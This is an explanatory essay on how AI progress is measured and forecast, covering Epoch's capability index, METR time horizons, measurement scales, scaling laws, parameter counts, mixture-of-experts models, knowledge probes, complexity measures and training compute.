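# Measuring capability and complexity for forecasting AI progress

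## What a forecast needs from a measure

Two of the best-known charts of AI progress plot many of the same models but have different shapes. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. The record ECI score climbs along a nearly straight line. The other chart shows the time horizon, a measure from the Berkeley nonprofit METR. It is the length of task that a system completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record time horizon grows exponentially. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks apart, the ECI rose from 150 to 155 and the time horizon from 293 minutes to 719.

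The ECI line is nearly straight, but it steepens in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The slope is 6 points a year for older models and 14 points a year since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Even so, a reader would expect fairly steady gains from the ECI chart alone and far more dramatic ones from the time-horizon chart alone.

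Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will be able to do some stated thing, or how much they will be able to do by a stated date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the speed of progress underlies both large bets and policy discussions about AI infrastructure. Forecasters want to predict capability, meaning what a system can do when asked. Nobody observes capability directly, so forecasters have to use scores. A score helps only if it tracks capability and still means the same thing next year.

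### The parts of a dated forecast

A forecast of when an event will happen needs a quantity to extrapolate, the rate at which it changes, and a threshold that represents the event.

Suppose the best system today has a time horizon of 12 hours, horizons double every four months, and the threshold is a task that takes a person a working month, about 167 hours. Reaching the threshold takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings, which is about 15 months. If the doubling time is seven months instead, the wait is about 27 months. If the doubling time stays at four months but the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, the wait is about 30 months. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon is 6 hours, the forecast slips by one doubling, or four months. A tenfold error shifts it by about 13 months, roughly as much as changing the doubling time from four months to seven.

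A measure can become unreliable at high levels of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the working-month forecast depends on that range. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, made the growing difficulty of measurement part of their headline. The way a measure is calculated can also change. Epoch AI has moved the ECI to a new statistical method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. That may well be an improvement, but anyone who joins scores from before and after such a change risks plotting a jump caused by the new method and not by better models.

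Growth rates are hard to determine precisely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of its four metrics, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and tested each curve on data not used to fit it. On three of the metrics, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. Several faster-growing curves also did well on individual metrics, and the paper concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Those curves give similar values for the past but diverge over the next few years, the period a forecast needs to cover. The data also can't show when growth will level off. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

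Thresholds fail when they are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been crossed, or when they are precise but don't correspond to the event people care about. "Transformative AI" has the first problem. It was originally defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and whether that happens depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI. An eight-hour time horizon has the second problem. METR says it isn't equivalent to a day's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

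### Order, distance and a true zero

The kind of scale a number is on determines what a forecaster can validly do with it. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in 1946, and temperature illustrates most of it.

Ranking three days as cold, warm and hot uses an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Converting to Fahrenheit preserves this, since the three readings become 50, 68 and 86, which are still evenly spaced. The conversion doesn't preserve ratios. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so the 20-degree day isn't really "twice as hot" as the 10-degree day. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and on it the same two days are about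 283 and 293, a difference of about 3.5%.

Deciding which model is better requires only a measure that ranks models. Most benchmarks can do this, at least roughly, because a model that scores higher usually has more of whatever the benchmark tests.

Determining whether progress is speeding up requires a measure with equal intervals. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic examining the company's data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had run 1.9 times faster since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure describes capability only if a point near the top of the index represents the same improvement as a point lower down. If points get easier to earn as models get better, some of the speed-up comes from the scale. A confidence interval of this sort ordinarily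 takes the scale as given, so it doesn't account for this error.

The choice of scale also determines whether progress counts as steady. A horizon that grows from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 hours gains more hours at each step, but it doubles every time. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizon before testing for acceleration, which turns constant doubling into a straight line. Its finding that the horizon accelerated therefore means that the doublings came faster. In raw hours, the older trend would have counted as acceleration too.

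Saying that one system is twice as capable as another requires a measure with a true zero, which Epoch AI's ECI lacks. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but setting them at 0 and 1 would fit the data equally well, so the ratio between their scores is meaningless. Time horizons do have a true zero, and a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. That makes them a ratio scale for task length, but it doesn't establish whether a system that handles tasks twice as long is twice as capable.

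A forecaster can predict when a time horizon will reach 167 hours without knowing how much capability an hour represents. Extending an exponential in hours gives the same date as extending a straight line in log-hours, because taking logs transforms the threshold along with the curve. The forecast still requires the trend to hold and the threshold to be meaningful. Claims about the size of a leap or a change of pace, however, depend on how much capability each interval on the scale represents.

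### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Raw percentage scores make a poor interval scale because a gain from 50% to 60% needn't represent the same progress on an easy test as on a hard one, and no score can exceed 100%. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed in educational testing, is meant to address these problems by estimating test-takers' ability and question difficulty together on one scale.

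The simplest version uses a single logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. A system whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one whose ability is 1 unit below succeeds 27% of the time. Statisticians also use the curve to infer differences in ability from scores. If one model scores 88% on a test and another scores 27%, the first is 3 units more able. With enough models and overlapping tests, a computer can estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared.

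Tests also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. A common extension multiplies the gap by a number specific to each test, called its discrimination. With a discrimination of 2, an advantage of one unit is enough for 88%.

The assumed curve, which statisticians call the link function, determines the distances. Under the logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% covers 2 units, and so does going from 88% to 98%. A forecaster who accepts this curve therefore accepts that gains of 38 and 10 percentage points are the same amount of progress. Under the cumulative normal curve, which looks very similar on a graph, the second step is about 22% shorter than the first. The order of the models is the same under both curves, but small differences in spacing partly reflect the statistician's choice of curve rather than facts about AI.

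Still, the linear trend in the ECI and the exponential trend in METR's time horizon are findings, each on its own scale, and aren't produced by the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the approach behind the ECI, reports that estimated capabilities rise linearly over time even though the model contains no information about dates or compute. METR's time horizon comes from a closely related model that uses the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian observe that release dates enter only when the results are plotted.

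### Whether the score captures the capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people want it to measure. A measure can be precise and repeatable but still capture the wrong thing. For example, a timed arithmetic test would rank accountants reliably, but it would be a poor guide to which of them can spot a fraud.

Nguyen and Fithian turn this into a checklist for scales like the time horizon, which express ability in an outside unit. They ask whether the tasks resemble the real work, whether the unit (here, human time) has the same objective meaning from task to task, and whether one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well enough. The last two questions are narrower, and data can help answer them. They are whether the unit predicts which tasks a system will fail, and whether equal steps in the unit mean equal steps in difficulty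 everywhere on the scale.

They tested those last two on METR's data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but they allowed the line to curve. Human time predicted difficulty well overall. But between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on a logarithmic chart. They concluded that the measure works well on these tasks, but they assumed the rest of the checklist was satisfied and so did not test whether the tasks are the right ones.

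Most of the argument is over whether measured gains carry over to real work. Infobae reports that METR cautioned about its own Anthropic result, saying that the company's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Ramez Naam makes a much stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that extrapolations of the time horizon greatly overestimate the length of real research task an AI can finish. Usage data has its own problems, since staff choose which tasks to hand over, but it provides evidence about real work that a better curve fit cannot.

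### Capability and complexity

Some candidate measures for forecasting describe how large or complex a system is, or how hard a task is, rather than how well a system performs. Forecasters use them because they expect them to track capability, but they are distinct from it. A program of a few hundred lines can play noughts and crosses perfectly, while an enormous neural network with random weights can't do anything useful.

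The complexity of a system is how much structure it has. For a neural network the usual count is of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training a language model consists largely of showing it tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a word or part of one, and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. The work involved comes in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. A widely used approximation links the three:

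training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. For networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

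Task complexity concerns what makes a task hard, and the amount of work is a poor measure of it. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. Debugging a complicated system can't be divided that way, because each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

Kolmogorov complexity is an exact mathematical definition of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of digits or a file of network parameters, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of pi also have very low complexity, though they look patternless. A million random digits almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the digits themselves.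 The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a program could use it to search all possible strings and print the first one that no program shorter than a billion bits can produce. But the search program would itself be far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. A compression program can give an upper limit on an object's complexity, but there is no general way to tell how far below that limit the true value lies.

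## Parameter counts and the complexity of a model

Parameter count was the first widely used measure of language models. Developers published it, and anyone who has a model can count its parameters without running a test. The count rose from 1.5 billion for GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, to 175 billion for GPT-3 in May 2020. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) still charts the published counts from a database that Epoch AI maintains.

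Researchers also had evidence that larger models performed better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a power law linking a language model's parameter count to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Each doubling of the parameter count reduced the loss by about the same percentage. Laboratories responded by building larger models, which they expected to be better.

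### The comparison with the brain

Most parameters are weights on the connections between a network's small processing units, called neurons. Synapses connect the neurons in a brain, so people compare parameter counts with synapse counts. Common estimates give the human brain around 100 trillion synapses, and some are ten times higher. By the lower estimate, GPT-3 had about one parameter for every 570 synapses in the brain.

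In mid-2020, a forecaster who used the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses as a threshold for parameter counts could have predicted that models would reach it in early 2022. Parameter counts had risen 117-fold in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, doubling every 2.2 months, and another 9.2 doublings at that pace would have brought them to 100 trillion. Kimi K3, a very large 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 3% of the threshold.

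The extrapolation failed partly because developers choose a model's size, and they stopped multiplying it by a hundred when that became expensive and other improvements became cheaper. The threshold has even less support. It depends on one parameter doing about as much as one synapse, which nobody has shown. A parameter is a single stored number, while a synapse changes its behaviour over milliseconds as well as over years. The comparison also counts the whole brain, although much of it handles balance and movement. And it depends on size being the bottleneck, so that a network with enough connections would have human abilities whatever data it learned from.

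Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a different lesson from the same numbers in 2023. He pointed out that large language models had perhaps a hundredth of the brain's connections yet held far more knowledge than any one person, and suggested that their learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. If he is right, models don't need to match the brain's synapse count. Otherwise, some other difference between brains and networks explains the gap, and we still can't use the count to predict when that difference will close.

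### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that bigger models are not always better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and training tokens. Their laboratory, DeepMind, had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

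Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. In a fuller count, Hoffmann and colleagues got 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher, so the two models used about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

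The result was a prediction come true, which makes it stronger evidence than a lucky comparison of two models would be. Hoffmann and colleagues first trained over 400 smaller models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by having too little data. With their fitted values (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the shortage of parameters adds about 0.05 to Gopher's loss and 0.08 to Chinchilla's. The shortage of data adds 0.25 for Gopher and 0.16 for Chinchilla, so Gopher's builders had put much of their compute into reducing the smaller of these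 two losses.

Kaplan's group had advised that when compute increases tenfold, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group scheduled step sizes. Training runs usually take smaller steps towards the end, and the loss drops as the steps shrink. Kaplan's group used one schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, before the steps had shrunk, which made training on modest amounts of data look less effective than it is.

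Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers also pay for each use of a model, and smaller models cost less to run, so a developer that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends. A model's published size therefore reflects its developer's business plans as well as the state of the art.

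Parameter count alone can seriously mislead a forecaster. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but performs better, so a chart of size alone would have shown a steep drop.

### Total and active parameters

Most of the largest models with published designs no longer have a single parameter count, because they use a mixture-of-experts design. This design splits parts of the network into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a common variant in which every token also passes through some shared experts. In the first few layers of that model, a fixed rule picks the other experts based on the token's identity.

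Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts and to 2 shared experts. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Training it takes about 6 × 104 billion operations per token, one twenty-seventh of what an ordinary network of the same total size would need.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) collect the published figures. Three pairs of successive open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) show how the two counts move:

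| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (2026) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

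The total parameter count of Alibaba's Qwen grew by 69% while its active count shrank by 23%. *Supercharging Olmo-core* describes a trend towards faster growth in the total than in the active count, though the Kimi pair runs slightly against it. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* notes that reports calculate the active count differently. It can give only a range of 33 to 56 billion for LongCat-2.0, because that model activates more parameters for some tokens than for others.

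Total parameter count has also been a poor guide to progress over time. Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, had about 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has slightly fewer but is far more capable.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so published parameter counts leave out the models forecasters most need data on. Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price and speed, using assumptions about the hardware that runs it, but these estimates can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

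### Capability per parameter

Models of a given size have also improved, and *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure how fast. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, so a 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

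To calculate effective size, Xiao and colleagues first trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula like Hoffmann's that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data. These models were too weak to score above chance on most tests, so the researchers used larger, publicly available models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to test score. For any new model, they can use the curve to convert its score to a loss, then use the formula to find the reference size that would give that loss, assuming one trillion training tokens.

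They applied this to 29 open base models (models not yet trained as assistants) on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached so far doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral's release, with 35% of the parameters. The published version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025. It gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

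Some of the estimate relies on a large extrapolation. The reference models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the method uses them to estimate how a reference model hundreds of times larger would have performed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. The method also counts improvements specific to those five benchmarks as density, for instance when developers train on similar questions.

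The law can't hold for long across everything a model does. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years is a factor of about 1,250, so a 56-million-parameter model would have to match the abilities of a 70-billion-parameter one. A small network could plausibly learn to reason much better than today's do, but it is much less plausible that it could store all the knowledge in the larger one.

### Facts as a gauge of size

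*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint first posted in April and since revised, argues that good training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. Nobody can deduce the founding year of an obscure museum, for example. Specifying the year takes around 9 bits, even with a rough idea of the era, and earlier experiments suggest that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, therefore built a test on the premise that the number of obscure facts a model can recall should reveal roughly how large it is.

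The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as when a given institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted them with a ladder of six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model on the ladder answers it correctly and the third doesn't. He then ran 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

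accuracy = slope × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among these models (R² = 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts knowledge better than the active count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. That makes sense if a model's facts are spread across all its experts, including those not used for a given token.

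Li also checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If knowledge followed the Densing Law, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, but across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 it rose by 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Scores on standard benchmarks rose much faster at a fixed size, by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

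The line can also be used to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy, but the estimate is imprecise. The 90% prediction interval spans about a factor of three in either direction, so Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. An error of 5 points in accuracy is enough to double the estimated size. Refusals can easily cause an error that large, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that can't. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 without extended reasoning are about 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models.

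Estimates for closed models have already changed a great deal. In April Li put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran his code and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li had written that it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which often lose points for wrong guesses, and so distorted the fitted line. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the top closed models from around 10 trillion to around 1.5 trillion. Li replied that reasonable scoring choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, so it no longer needs to raise negative scores to zero.

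A high R² on open models didn't prevent any of this, because several scoring rules fit the open models almost equally well but give different results for the closed ones. Only two of the model sizes in the calibration set are a trillion parameters or more, so the upper end of the fitted line is mostly extrapolation.

The finding about time is much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis with adjustments for each vendor and model family, with and without the scoring error, and the trend stayed close to zero. They object to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover recall of rare facts. Their objection seems right, and it is compatible with both results. Models need fewer and fewer parameters to solve a given maths problem, but about as many as ever to recall a given rare fact, such as one about a particular museum.

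The total parameter count measures how much a model can store. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could hold at most roughly 0.7 to 1.4 terabytes of facts. The active count measures the arithmetic behind each token, which accounts for much of the cost of running the model. Neither count measures how well a model uses what it has stored, or how long it works on a problem before answering. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells as the stronger reasoner, has barely more factual knowledge than GPT-5.5 (0.9 points in accuracy). A model that can search the web also has less need to store facts. For forecasting, parameter counts are most useful as one factor in calculating training compute.

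### Effective parameters and description length

Statisticians have known for decades that counting parameters is a crude way to measure a model's complexity. In *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models*, Rahmouni (2026) distinguishes architectural complexity, which anyone can determine from the design before training, from statistical complexity, the flexibility that a trained model uses to fit its data. A huge network can have low statistical complexity if its training constrains it.

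The effective number of parameters is the oldest attempt to measure this flexibility. It is based on how far a fitted curve moves at a data point when that point is raised by one unit and the curve is refitted. Adding up these movements, with each point raised separately, gives the effective number of parameters. For an ordinary regression, the sum equals the number of coefficients. A straight line gives 2, however many points there are, and a curve that passes through all 50 points of a data set gives 50.

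Training that penalises large coefficients lowers a model's effective number of parameters. In ridge regression, the standard example, a direction in which the data vary with strength s counts as s/(s + λ) of a parameter, where λ is the size of the penalty. A two-parameter model with directions of strength 100 and 1 and a penalty of 1 has 0.99 + 0.5, or about 1.5, effective parameters.

The calculation is exact only when the fitted values depend linearly on the data, which isn't true of a language model. Approximations for neural networks generally use the curvature of the loss, and the full table of curvatures has one row and one column for each parameter. For Kimi K3, the table would have about 8 × 10²⁴ entries. Researchers can approximate such tables, but nobody seems to have published an effective parameter count for a frontier model or a forecast based on one.

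Description length takes a different approach. It treats a model as a way of compressing data and adds up two costs:

description length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

A complicated model is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more than the model's own length. This criterion is a practical version of Kolmogorov complexity that uses a particular code instead of the shortest possible program.

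The length of the data once encoded with the model is easy to calculate, because the loss is a code length. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits to encode it. The length of the model's own description is harder to calculate. Writing out Kimi K3's parameters at 16 bits each takes 5.6 terabytes, but that is only an upper limit, and probably a very loose one. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed in 2018 how to avoid the problem. The sender transmits the training program instead of the parameters, then encodes each batch of data with the model before training it on that batch. The receiver can decode each batch by training an identical copy of the model on the batches already received. The total length is roughly the area under the loss curve during a first pass through the data.

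A laboratory could therefore calculate a description length for a frontier model from its own training records. Outsiders can't do this for closed laboratories, which don't release those records. Two results are also comparable only if they use the same data. Even so, description length comes closest of these measures to having a forecasting record. Hoffmann's formula for the loss in effect predicts how many bits per token a future model will need, and it correctly predicted that a model four times smaller than Gopher would do better with the same training compute. The formula doesn't predict when a model will be able to do a particular job.

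### The learning coefficient

In a neural network, different parameter settings can give the same model. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output, and many other changes also leave the output the same. Standard formulas for model complexity assume that each setting gives a different model. Statisticians call models that violate this assumption "singular", and Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with them.

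Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of parameter settings with near-optimal loss shrinks as the allowed excess loss falls. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. For example, if a model has two parameters and its excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is just w₁², because w₂ has no effect, these settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

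In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, so the second example effectively has one parameter, although it is written with two. The Bayesian information criterion, which Rahmouni reviews, is a standard formula for comparing models. When its usual form is halved, it penalizes a model with k parameters by (k/2) × log n after n observations. For singular models, Watanabe's theory replaces k/2 with λ, which can be far smaller.

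Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating it by taking a random walk around the trained parameters and recording how much the loss rises. If the loss barely rises, many nearby settings are about equally good, and λ is low. The method requires access to the parameters and some care in setting up the random walk, which affects the estimate. Most published estimates are for models far smaller than frontier models, and researchers use them to detect stages in training. A laboratory could probably try the method on its largest models. No forecast of AI progress appears to use λ, and it isn't obvious how one would, because no one has established how λ relates to what a model can do.

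Rahmouni also describes the widely applicable information criterion, another tool from Watanabe's theory, which calculates an effective number of parameters from how much the model's predictions vary across plausible parameter settings. This requires many samples of those settings, but ordinary training produces only one. He concludes that no single complexity score suits every kind of model, and recommends reporting fit, complexity penalty and remaining uncertainty separately.

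### Statistical complexity and interacting parts

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, which is the opposite of what most people mean by complex. Peter Grassberger in 1986, and James Crutchfield and Karl Young in 1989, proposed measures that avoid this by quantifying how much information about a process's past one needs to keep to predict its future as well as possible. Crutchfield and Young named theirs statistical complexity, a narrower use of the term than Rahmouni's.

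Each causal state of a process is a group of all the pasts that lead to the same predictions. The statistical complexity is the entropy of these states, which is the average number of bits needed to specify which one the process is in. A fair coin has one state because past tosses don't help predict the next, so its complexity is 0 bits. An endless row of zeros also has a complexity of 0 bits. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two equally common states, so its complexity is 1 bit.

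A slightly richer example is a process that produces random binary digits but never two 1s in a row. After a 1, the next digit must be 0. After a 0, both digits are equally likely. The process spends a third of its time in the first state and two thirds in the second, and the entropy of this split is 0.92 bits.

Related measures quantify how much a system's parts depend on one another. The simplest, multi-information, adds up the entropies of the parts and subtracts the entropy of the whole. Two fair coins that always land the same way have 1 bit of entropy each and 1 bit together, so their multi-information is 1 bit. Two independent coins have a multi-information of 0.

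In *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines*, Kanwal, Grochow and Ay (2017) calculated four such measures on small networks of randomly updating units. They checked whether each measure was low for both rigid order and pure randomness and peaked somewhere in between. They report that there is no consensus on the best measure, because each captures some aspects of interaction better than others. One of the four can be negative, which is hard to interpret as an amount of complexity. In an experiment with a network that stores patterns, another measure, total information flow, tended to rise as the network was trained to store more patterns. This hints that interaction between a network's parts could track learning.

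Frontier models are far too large for these calculations. A network of 10 two-state units has 1,024 possible states and about a million possible transitions between them. A network of 100 units has around 10³⁰ states. Researchers could estimate from samples, or they could group the units, though the answer would then depend on how they grouped them. No published AI forecast seems to be based on any of these measures. The idea that difficulty comes from how parts interact may be more useful when applied to tasks than to networks.

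### Modis's forecast from complexity

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to business forecasting, tried to forecast from the growth of complexity over the whole of history rather than in AI models. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he merged lists of major turning points from various sources into a single series of milestones, from the Big Bang through the origin of life to the internet.

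He had no direct measure of complexity, so he inferred it from the spacing between milestones. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all the milestones are about equally important. The complexity each one adds is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. A milestone followed by a gap of 100 years adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 1,000 years.

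Modis fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the running total and found the present close to its midpoint, where growth is fastest. If that is right, change should slow from now on. He has argued on the same grounds that there won't be a technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes explosively fast. In a later article he pointed out that an exponential trend would have produced about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, and that he could find none comparable to the transistor or the internet.

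The most damaging criticism concerns the milestones. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, warned that lists of important events tend to get denser towards the present because people remember recent events in more detail. Modis's formula converts that density into complexity, so a bias in memory would look like acceleration. His later check has the same problem, since someone has to decide whether deep learning, for example, belongs on the same list as the transistor.

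The choice of curve matters just as much. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends, fitted a hyperbola to the rate of milestones in a version of Modis's list that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had used. The fit was extremely close, and the curve goes to infinity in 2029. Korotayev took this as a sign that the long acceleration would give way to a slowdown around then. Kurzweil had presented the same history as evidence that a singularity is coming.

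## Training compute and effective compute

Unlike parameter counts, training compute takes the amount of training data into account. A chart of training compute would have shown Gopher and Chinchilla nearly level. It would have missed that Chinchilla was better, but it would have been less misleading than a chart of model size. Training compute also puts ordinary and mixture-of-experts networks on one scale, and it has a true zero, so ratios between training runs are meaningful.

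Forecasters like compute mainly because it predicts a model's loss smoothly. If a developer always splits compute between parameters and tokens optimally under Hoffmann's formula, the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of that excess. The exponent varies with the training text and its tokenization. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from its own runs, which makes the reduction about 19%.

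Training compute has also grown steadily enough to extrapolate. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### From loss to useful abilities

A lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model will do what people want from it, such as write working code or answer questions correctly. Researchers call these uses downstream tasks, and loss predicts scores on them far less reliably than compute predicts loss.

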